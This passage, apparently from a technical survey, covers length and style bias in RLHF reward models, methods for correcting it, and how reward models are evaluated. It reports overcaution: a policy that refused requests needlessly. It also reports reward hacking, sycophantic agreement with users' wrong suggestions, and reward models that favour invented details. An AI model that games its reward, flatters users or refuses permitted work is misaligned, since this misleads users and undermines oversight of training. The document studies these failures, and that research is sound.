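The combined reward can also include users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta added a model that predicts whether a user will react to a message with a heart. Helpfulness kept a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. In live tests, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Strong optimisation also produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"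 Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so setting weights by popularity alone would work against safety.

Reasonable people can disagree about which weights produce better behaviour. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives the example of a sexually explicit request. A model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused. One trained with a weight of 0.5 declined to write explicit content but offered a romantic scene instead, which is more useful and carries more risk.

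The argument for a single score is that a training algorithm has to rank responses to reinforce one over another. Even Safe RLHF subtracts a multiple of its cost model's score from the reward. Explicit weights at least let others inspect and dispute the trade-offs between attributes, which nobody writes down when a preference score is learned from choices.

A single score applies the same trade-offs to every user and hides which quality has changed. For example, a safe refusal and a mediocre answer could both score 0.64. Developers can limit these problems by combining the scores only at the last step and tracking each one throughout training. They can also have people regularly grade a sample of responses, because a policy can learn to exploit errors in an individual head as well as in the total.

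## Balancing the data and correcting the model for length and style

If an audit shows that annotators reward length for its own sake, a developer can change the pairs before training or correct the reward model afterwards. Either correction can make the model penalise length or formatting even where people want it. Researchers call this overcorrection, and several recent reward models show signs of it.

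### Reweighting the tied pairs

In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, the two responses had equally good grades for truthfulness and instruction-following in 400 pairs, yet the longer one won 240 of these. The simplest remedy is to count those wins a little less and the 160 wins of shorter responses a little more:

- weight for a win by the longer response: 200 / 240 = 0.83
- weight for a win by the shorter response: 200 / 160 = 1.25

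Each side then has a total weight of 200. The weight multiplies the record's ranking loss. It should not multiply the eight grade terms, because the balance of the grades needs no correction.

Using the same two weights for all 400 pairs ignores the reasons why longer responses won. The verbosity grades show the damage:

| Verbosity grades in the tied pairs | Longer response wins | After weighting all ties | After weighting only the middle row |
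|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter "too short", longer "just right" | 83% | 77% | 83% |
| Both "just right" | 58% | 48% | 50% |
| Shorter "just right", longer "too verbose" | 30% | 22% | 30% |
| All ties | 60% | 50% | 56% |

Although the overall rate is now 50%, the reward model is trained less strongly to prefer a full answer to a skimpy one. Where both lengths were suitable, the weighting introduces a slight preference for the shorter response that the annotators did not have.

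Exempting every pair in which annotators marked one response "too short" or "too verbose" from reweighting is better. The 200 pairs in the middle row then get weights of 100/116 = 0.86 and 100/84 = 1.19, and all other pairs keep a weight of 1. Longer responses still win 56% of the ties, but that lead comes entirely from pairs in which annotators judged one length more suitable than the other.

These weights are estimates. The true win rate in the middle row could be from 51% to 65%, so the right weight for a longer response's win lies between 0.98 and 0.77. With so few pairs, a developer might reasonably apply half the correction. The halo effect is a bigger worry, because where it has influenced the verbosity grades, the exemption preserves the bias that the weights should remove.

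Weighting the ties also leaves length as a shortcut in the other 600 pairs, because the longer response has the better grades in 400 of them and the worse grades in 200. Weighting the 400 pairs by 0.75 and the 200 pairs by 1.5 gives each group a total weight of 300. The 600 pairs then carry about as much information as 533 equally weighted ones, and a labelling mistake in the smaller group counts twice as much as one in the larger group.

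### Matching pairs by length

Developers can also drop pairs until length no longer predicts the winner. Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs by the size of the length difference so that, for example, the chosen response was 40 to 50 tokens longer as often as the rejected one was. In the invented audit, longer responses won 640 times and shorter ones 360 times. Balancing would discard at least 280 of those 1,000 pairs, including many in which the longer response was more accurate. Reweighting achieves the same balance without discarding any pairs.

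A stricter form of matching keeps only pairs of nearly equal length. These pairs give the cleanest evidence about accuracy, since length cannot explain the choices, but they give the network no evidence about length. How the finished model scores a 1,000-word answer against a 100-word one then depends on what the network learned before. Matched pairs therefore work best as a supplement to ordinary ones.

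### Rewriting answers to change one thing

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so some researchers write pairs that differ in only one. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) adds pairs with similar content and different lengths, and pairs with different content and similar lengths. It reports less length bias in the reward model and more concise answers from the policy.

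The 45-word answer about why the sky is blue illustrates both kinds of pair. Swapping "short blue wavelengths" and "long red ones" makes the explanation false without changing the word count, so the true version should score clearly higher. Adding 45 words of repetition changes the length but not the information. If the user had asked a general question about the sky, a developer who wants the model to ignore such padding could train on this pair with a target of 0.5. But this user asked for two sentences, so the padded version is worse and the target should favour the original. Developers who generate length-only pairs therefore have to check whether the prompt implies a length.

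In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) first identify which superficial features raise a reward model's scores. They train a language model to generate possible reasons for the scores, then test each one by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If a feature moves the scores as predicted but has little to do with quality, they rewrite rejected answers to include it, check that the chosen answer is still better, and train on the result. They report less reward hacking and little loss of general judging ability.

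This recipe always adds the feature to the rejected answer. If the feature is a bulleted list, the model could learn that lists are bad, when the aim was to make it ignore them. Adding the same feature to an equal number of chosen answers would avoid this. Rewriting also leaves traces, such as phrases the rewriting model often uses, and a reward model may learn those. When measuring bias, *RATE* reduces this problem by comparing two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original.

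Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested two such recipes on five finished reward models, as baselines for a method of their own. They class them with *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, both from 2026, as training-based remedies. They measured accuracy on three sets of pairs:

- the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer is plainer than the worse one;
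- Arena-StyleConflict, 1,000 votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting;
- JudgeBiasBench, where the worse answer has some superficial appeal, such as an assertive tone.

Training on extra pairs built from existing data raised average accuracy on the three test sets by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 percentage points. Training on answers rewritten to change one attribute raised it by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points, although one of the five models got worse on the first two sets. These gains are useful, but a model could also achieve them by scoring long and decorated answers lower in general, because the first two sets contain no pairs in which such an answer is the better one.

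### Separate heads for length and quality

Apple's verbosity head does not limit how much the preference score depends on length, but other designs do. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trained a main model alongside a second one meant to absorb the length bias. ODIN (2024) needs only one network with two linear heads, one for quality and one for length. After training, developers discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score.

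Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build on the same design. They train both heads on the preference pairs and add this term to the loss:

|correlation(quality score, token count)| − correlation(length score, token count)

The first part pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, and the second pushes the length score to follow length closely. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads from overlapping.

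Bu and colleagues do not discard the length score. A third head reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

They compared this adaptive version with plain training, length balancing and ODIN on the human choices in WebGPT. All four reward models started from the same seven-billion-parameter language model.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of score and length | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer |
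|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The researchers call the pairs in the fourth column "length-sensitive" and conclude that balancing and ODIN overcorrect. But the column includes every pair in which the longer answer won, whether or not the user wanted a long one. Any model that stops relying on length will make more errors on those pairs and fewer on the others. A model with 59.1% accuracy that ignored length would fail on about 41% of both kinds. The balanced model's error rates of 44.3% and 37.2% are close to that, so it is only slightly biased towards short answers.

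The drop in overall accuracy is also ambiguous. The test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, so if those annotators had an unwanted preference for longer responses, a model that corrected for it would lose accuracy on the test.

The trained policies provide better evidence. The average answer had 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 261 after training with the plain reward model and 125 after training with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy's answer to the plain policy's in 25% of comparisons and the plain policy's in 45%. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and did about as well as the plain policy, with 28% wins and 31% losses. The adaptive policy averaged 228 tokens, with 37% wins and 28% losses. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, but the balanced policy's answers were also shorter on average than the starting model's, which suggests that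 balancing overcorrected for length.

When the researchers repeated the training with two other language models, the adaptive version was more accurate than balancing and ODIN but 1.2 and 0.3 points less accurate than plain training. It also learns the weight for each prompt from the annotators' choices, so if annotators reward padding on one kind of question, the third head will treat padding as appropriate for those questions.

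### Why zero correlation can be too low a target

Balancing and two-head training both aim for a score that does not correlate with length. This is the right aim only if longer answers are no better on average. Suppose a model scores answers by accuracy a and length v, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1:

score = a + w × v

Suppose a reward model's score is accuracy plus w times length, where both variables are standardized and have a correlation of 0.3. The score's covariance with length is then 0.3 + w, which is zero when w = −0.3. With that weight, the model scores an answer 0.3 points lower than an equally accurate one that is one standard deviation shorter. With w = 0, the model would give both answers the same score, but its scores would still correlate with length because longer answers tend to be more accurate in these data.

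Verbosity and helpfulness were more strongly correlated in HelpSteer than in the newer HelpSteer2. If the helpfulness ratings are sound, forcing that correlation to zero would do noticeable harm with HelpSteer but hardly any with HelpSteer2.

### Calibrating scores after training

A developer who has only a finished reward model can still correct its scores. The crudest method subtracts a fixed penalty, often 0.001 points per character, which lowers the score by one point for every extra 1,000 characters. But reward models' scales differ widely, so the same penalty can be too strong for one model and have no effect on another.

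Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the model's own scores:

1. Score a large batch of responses and record the length of each.
2. For each length, estimate the average score of responses of about that length. The researchers fit a separate line around each point and give nearby responses more weight.
3. Subtract that average from each response's score.

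Suppose answers of about 300 words score 2.0 on average and answers of about 100 words score 1.2. A 300-word answer that scores 2.5 is then 0.5 above the average for its length, and a 100-word answer that scores 2.0 is 0.8 above. Calibration therefore ranks the shorter answer first, even though its original score is lower.

The method needs no labels or retraining, and calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor. In tests on 33 reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a length penalty, it raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point. Calibrating for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised scores by 1.86 points.

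*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small extra network to learn the curve relating length to score. Both methods can handle a bias that levels off for very long responses, which a fixed penalty per character cannot.

Calibration assumes that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths, so it overcorrects where longer answers are better on average. A developer could weaken this assumption with Apple's grades by estimating the averages only from responses that annotators marked "just right" for length and free of other issues. If the grades are sound, these responses are about equally good, and any rise in score with length is more likely to be bias. Nobody appears to have published a test of this variant.

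### Changing neurons while the model scores

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) corrects the reward model's internal signals instead of its final score. Its method, CIRM, identifies neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. Whenever the model scores a response, CIRM replaces the activity of each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with that neuron's median over 500 test items. This prevents the rest of the network from using those neurons to distinguish responses by these features.

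In one example, a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. The reward model FsfairX gave −3.03 to a long answer that used bold type and invented an "autumn hormone", and −3.05 to a short, correct one. With CIRM, the scores were −3.13 and −3.06, so the correct answer ranked first.

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a length penalty and with Huang and colleagues' calibration on RM-Bench:

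| Reward model and correction | Correct answer is the more styled one | Correct answer is the plainer one | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, calibration | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
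| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Calibration turned FsfairX's strong bias towards elaborate answers into a clear bias against them, but the last column doesn't show this change because overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The same calibration nearly removed GRM's bias, bringing its figures to 69.5% and 67.0%.

The researchers describe CIRM as free of such trade-offs. It did lose very little where the styled answer was correct, but it also corrected very little, and FsfairX still failed on half the pairs in which the plainer answer was right. This may be partly because the search for the best settings selected only about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, compared with 21,000 in the smaller GRM.

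CIRM's results with policies look better. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on these choices. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with its own, rose from 49.7% to 51.2% with CIRM and fell to 47.1% with calibration. Calibration had the higher length-adjusted win rate, at 43.1% against 39.5% for CIRM. Answers averaged 2,345 characters with CIRM and 1,929 with calibration. The choice between them depends on whether users would have wanted the extra 400 or so characters, which neither win rate measures.

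### Newer models that penalise length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can become longer without becoming more or less correct. For each question they had a language model write a correct solution, a wrong one of similar length, and a much wordier version of the correct one. The averages were 171, 184 and 477 words. They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one:

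| Reward model | Brief correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Brief, after repair | Long, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

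DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of equal length, and it chose the long correct answer mainly for its length. The four newer models show the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer higher than a long correct one 44% of the time, compared with 19% when the correct answer was brief. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create a bias toward short ones.

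A reward model shouldn't rank a correct solution below a wrong one because the correct one is padded, though it can reasonably score 171 words of working above 477, since a reader may well prefer the shorter version. However, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the wordy versions and may have added muddled steps while keeping the right final answer. The newer reward models might have penalized those steps, not just the length.

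The repair removes a single direction from the embedding. Averaging the embeddings of the long correct answers and subtracting the average for the brief ones gives a list of numbers that points from "brief" to "long". Scaled to length 1, this is the direction p. For each new response with embedding h, the repair computes:

new embedding = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how strongly the embedding points towards "long", and the formula subtracts that component. If the preference head has weights w, this changes the response's score by −(w · p)(p · h). Long answers therefore lose points when the head rewards length (w · p is positive) and gain points when it penalises length (w · p is negative), which is why the same formula could help both DeBERTa and the newer models.

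The repair lowered average accuracy only slightly on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest drops were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues describe the repaired models as no worse than the originals, but their test allowed for a drop of up to five points.

A direction learned from mathematics may not suit other prompts. AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores on RewardBench 2 already had a correlation of 0.37 with length, and the repair increased this to 0.44. The researchers see this as the intended correction of a model that had penalised length. It could equally mean that the model penalises length in mathematics and favours it elsewhere, in which case the repair makes it favour length elsewhere even more. For a later test, in which each reward model had to pick the best of 64 answers to general prompts, they computed a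 new direction from such prompts. The repair then cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. It did better on this measure than Huang and colleagues' calibration, which estimates one curve for all prompts together.

The same technique works for some aspects of tone. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Removing a direction for expressed uncertainty brought the penalty close to zero for most models. Agreement with the user was much harder to separate from quality. When AllenAI-Llama-8B was wrong about a mathematics question and the user suggested the right answer, the model accepted it 96% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction cut this to 28% but raised its acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%.

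### Choosing edits for each dataset

BiasReducer also removes directions, but it picks which ones to remove for each new set of responses. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and flattery of the user. The method has three steps:

1. A small encoder learns one number for each attribute from natural differences between responses, such as word counts, and, for most attributes, from rewrites that raise or lower the attribute.
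2. For each attribute, the method finds the direction in the embedding that varies with this number and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights of the preference head. A multiple of 1 makes the score uncorrelated with the attribute's number on the data used for fitting.
3. Given new responses without preference labels, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the current scores depend on them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits.

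On the three benchmarks described earlier, this raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, more than either form of extra training. Choosing edits separately for each dataset helped. On JudgeBiasBench, a single edit gained 6.0 points when selected for that benchmark, but only 1.0 when selected once on the original training data.

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with one of the edited reward models. Using it instead of the unedited model shortened the average answer from 331 to 285 words for one policy and from 318 to 291 for the other. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the first policy's answers higher with the edited model than with the unedited one (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and the second policy's about the same.

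BiasReducer can overcorrect because of how it sets the strength of an edit. It picks the multiple that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than two points. That multiple can exceed 1, which reverses the score's correlation with length or style instead of removing it. Two points amount to about 263 of the 13,172 held-out pairs, and all of these could be pairs in which people rightly chose the longer answer. Two of the three benchmarks could not detect such a loss, because the longer or more decorated answer is always wrong in them. A developer who uses the method should also test it on pairs in which annotators marked the shorter answer "too short", and lower the multiple if accuracy on those pairs drops.

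### Matching the correction to the finding

The right correction depends on what the audit found, and sometimes the best choice is to leave length alone:

| Finding | First correction to try | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses win only where they have better grades or the shorter one was "too short" | None for length; collect more pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate | A length penalty would remove detail that users want |
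| Longer responses win although both were "just right" | Reweight those pairs only | The halo effect may have hidden similar pairs under "too short" |
| The lead disappears when both responses come from the same model | Collect more pairs from the same model | A penalty would punish the better model's answers |
| Removing the formatting changes annotators' choices | Add rewritten pairs with the formatting equally often on each side | If only rejected answers have it, the model learns to dislike it |
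| The labels look balanced, but the trained model favours length | Remove a length direction, or calibrate on equally graded responses | A direction from one subject may not suit another |
| Length helps on some kinds of prompt and hurts on others | Let the weight on length depend on the prompt | The weight can learn the annotators' bias as well |
| The model ranks long correct answers below wrong ones | Weaken the earlier correction, then remove any remaining length direction | The repair may add a taste for length elsewhere |

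If the problem is in the labels, it makes sense to correct the data first. The verbosity grades make it possible to preserve the pairs in which people wanted a longer answer, whereas most corrections to a finished model treat all long answers alike. Correcting the data requires another training run, so calibrating the model or removing a direction is more practical for a reward model that somebody else trained.

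Corrections can also interfere with one another. Huang and colleagues measured how much a chatbot's win rate changed when they told it to be concise or detailed. Calibration alone reduced this sensitivity to between 9% and 12% for eight reward models. Combining calibration with a length penalty had worked best on RewardBench, but it raised the sensitivity again for seven of the eight models, in one case from 9.0% to 25.6%. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened the policy's answers as intended but made their tone overconfident. It is therefore safer to apply one correction at a time and repeat the audit's checks on the reward model's own scores before adding another.

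## Testing the reward model alone and with a policy

A developer can check a reward model against recorded choices in minutes, but finding out what a policy learns from the model's scores takes a training run. A reward model that predicts the recorded choices well can still produce a poor policy.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The basic test uses pairs that the developer kept out of training and counts how often the chosen response gets the higher preference score. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because people disagree. Apple's graders differ on 20–30% of its data. If two graders differ on a quarter of the pairs, the best possible accuracy against one grader's choices is somewhere between 75% and 85%:

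- If half the pairs are coin tosses and everyone agrees on the rest, the model gets the agreed half right and half of the coin tosses, which makes 75%.
- If every pair splits people 85 to 15, two graders differ on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of pairs, and a model that always sides with the majority is right 85% of the time.

An accuracy of 95% on such data would suggest a leak, such as the same prompts in the training and test sets.

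The accuracy ceiling also depends on the preference level. If Apple's soft-label targets match the real share of people who prefer the chosen response, the ceiling is 95% for "significantly better" pairs and 65% for "negligibly better" ones. A score of 63% on the weakest pairs is then close to the ceiling, while a score of 85% on the strongest could still improve by ten points. Overall accuracy combines the levels, so it rises when a new batch contains more easy pairs, even if the model hasn't changed.

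The attribute grades can be used to divide the test pairs more finely. Pairs that differ only in their truthfulness grades show whether the preference score responds to accuracy, although the halo effect makes the original annotators' grades a weak check. Some groups are very small. If 2% of responses have a harmlessness issue, a test set of 2,000 pairs has at most 80 pairs with different harmlessness grades.

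The most important split here is by length. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, annotators preferred the longer response 640 times. Suppose two reward models are each right on 750 pairs of this kind:

| Held-out pairs | Number | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred | 640 | 576 (90%) | 480 (75%) |
| Shorter response preferred | 360 | 174 (48%) | 270 (75%) |
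| All pairs | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 750 (75%) |

Model A does no better than chance when the shorter response is the better one, and its overall accuracy doesn't show this. Always picking the longer response would score 64% overall.

Model B may not be the better model, because some of the labels in the first row would have come from annotators who rewarded padding. Testing on pairs where both responses were graded "just right" for verbosity reveals any remaining preference for length, and testing on pairs where the shorter response was graded "too short" reveals overcorrection.

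In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues compared reward models from 2024 with 16,038 choices by users of Chatbot Arena. On hard prompts, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, scores only length, agreed with users 59.8% of the time, about as often as NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model (59.3%). On questions with checkable answers, the baseline scored 46%, below chance, while NVIDIA's model scored 61%.

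Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to train nine policies and collected 12,190 votes on the policies' responses. A reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt predicted these votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Nine policies is a small sample, but the finding makes sense because a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness on any kind of prompt it trains on. A developer should therefore judge a reward model by its accuracy on the weakest category that has enough prompts to measure.

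### Public benchmarks

Held-out pairs come from the same annotators and models as the training data, so they share its biases. Public benchmarks provide an outside check.

Most tasks in RewardBench 2 offer four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing scores 25%. These tasks cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Another category has questions with several right answers and tests whether the model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged 70.1%. Lamparth and colleagues note that the benchmark's makers found high scores may not carry over to training when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

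RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect an error when the wrong answer is written in a more elaborate style. It presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. In the easy setting the right answer is the more elaborate one, in the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting the right answer is plainer. The top model in the original 2024 tests scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard. The hard score is worse than guessing, but the other two raised the model's average to about 70%.

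Scores on the hard setting were still low for the five reward models that Liu and colleagues used to test BiasReducer in 2026. The table shows them before any correction, next to scores on the votes in which Arena users rejected a longer answer with at least as much formatting:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard setting | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
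| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Average | 52.5% | 32.8% |

The corrections raised the averages to 60.8% and about 51%. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger models score higher. For example, NVIDIA's yes-or-no principle model scored 80.5% on the hard setting in 2025.

The two columns measure different things. The smallest model is the best of the five at rejecting an elaborate wrong answer, but when users prefer the less elaborate answer, it agrees with them only 23% of the time. RM-Bench's wrong answers contain errors, whereas a user may reject a long answer just because it is long. The highest achievable score is also lower in the Arena column, because each label is one person's vote.

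JudgeBiasBench tests a wider range of superficially appealing features, including an assertive tone, and the same corrections helped least on this benchmark. A model that simply gives low scores to long or confident answers would do well on it, as it would on the hard setting of RM-Bench.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) provides a test that can catch this overcorrection. Each of its 1,097 items has four acceptable responses in different styles, each paired with a prompt that only that response suits. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the precise legal meaning, while a long, chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always favors short responses would fail on the second prompt. The best of 24 models picked the right response out of four 49% of the time and ranked 70% of pairs correctly. Language models wrote the prompts and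 did most of the checking, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so some of the errors may be due to wrong labels.

### Testing whether the embedding contains an attribute

MRMBench tests a reward model's embeddings instead of its preference score. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) freeze the reward model and train a small classifier on its embeddings to predict one attribute label. They do this for harmlessness, using labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, and for the five HelpSteer attributes. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings contain information about the attribute.

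On the harder version, with three classes per attribute, the best of the published 8-billion-parameter models averaged 67.0%. A baseline reward model of the same size, trained on open-source preference data, scored 62.0%.

Some of the scores probably reflect only how common each label is. On the easier version, five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave every response the most common label. Verbosity has the same problem in the harder version, where three reward models scored exactly 62.1% and the best reached only 66.6%. A developer who runs this test should compare each score with the share of responses that have the most common label.

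Wang, Huo and their co-authors found correlations above 0.8 between these scores and the win rates of policies trained with ten reward models. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and more data tends to improve everything, so almost any sensible measure would have correlated with the win rates.

A classifier also can't show how the preference head uses the information the classifier finds. For Apple's format, the test is most useful for comparing a model trained with the attribute grades to one trained without them, to see whether the grades changed the embedding.

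### How well these scores predict a policy's behaviour

Lamparth and colleagues review several attempts to connect benchmark scores with training results. In one, researchers built ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and trained policies on them. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with the quality of best-of-N selection and at 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by reinforcement learning, with other reward models judging quality. In another, the reward model that scored highest of four on RewardBench produced the worst policy, though the policies differed by only 1.2 points and each came from one run. Four of the nine policies in Frick and colleagues' study scored slightly below the model they started from, but these differences were within the margin of error.

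Benchmark scores are therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models. They are much weaker evidence that a particular correction worked.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues tested what a length penalty does to a policy besides shortening its answers. They trained the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the response. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled four responses of up to 256 tokens for each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers ran each penalty setting with four random seeds, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps each.

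They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short written answers, and asked for a probability with each answer. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability.

| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
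| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The largest penalty shortened responses by 17% and raised calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.25 to 0.41. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the increase in error. Agreement with the user did not change significantly.

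The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that training pressure moves from the corrected feature to another. In their explanation, reward models tend to favour confident answers over hedged ones, and hedging is one of the first things a policy drops to shorten its answers.

The evidence for a real loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Confidence rose by four points and accuracy fell by fifteen, so the policy became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. The researchers did not check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, and they did not measure refusals. MMLU requires only a single letter, so a stable MMLU score does not rule out general damage to written answers. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. With the largest penalty, the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to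 52%. All of these results come from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Other evidence makes the general pattern plausible. An independent audit of the same Skywork model found ten features that the model rewarded but a strong language model disfavored, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. In an earlier experiment with the same type of penalty, the policy's win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policy refused requests needlessly.

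Lamparth and colleagues also tested corrections to finished reward models. They used five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers and applied Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the average score for each length. When answers to all the general prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Only the correlation within a prompt matters for picking an answer, because the choice is always among answers to the same prompt. With one reward model, the share of correct picks on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

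Removing a length direction from the embedding, a method from a team with some of the same members, worked better. The corrected model's picks beat the uncorrected model's for four of the five reward models, but won only 46.2% of the time for the fifth.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell a removed bias from a moved one

The same paper has a proof that no score on a fixed set of responses can settle whether a correction succeeded. The idea fits in a small example. Describe each response by its length, its confidence and its accuracy, and scale each so that its standard deviation is 1. Users care only about accuracy. The uncorrected reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length:

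before: score = length + confidence + accuracy

after: score = confidence + accuracy

In the test set, the three features are unrelated. In the answers of the model that training starts from, they may not be. Once length earns no reward, answers get shorter, and any feature that goes along with length in those answers changes too:

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

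change in accuracy = −(correlation of length and accuracy) / β

Here β is the weight on the drift penalty, set to 1 in the table. The four rows are four starting models:

| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
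| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting model, which the test set leaves out. The test set and both reward models are the same in every row, so any number computed from them is the same too, even one that uses the true quality of every test response. Adding more test pairs or more kinds of bias to the test set would not change this.

A companion proof says that comparing the policies trained before and after the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart.

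The first proof depends on the test responses having a different mix of features from the starting model's own answers. This is usually true of public benchmarks, but a developer can avoid it by testing on answers sampled from the starting model. The developer can then estimate what the trained policy would produce by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

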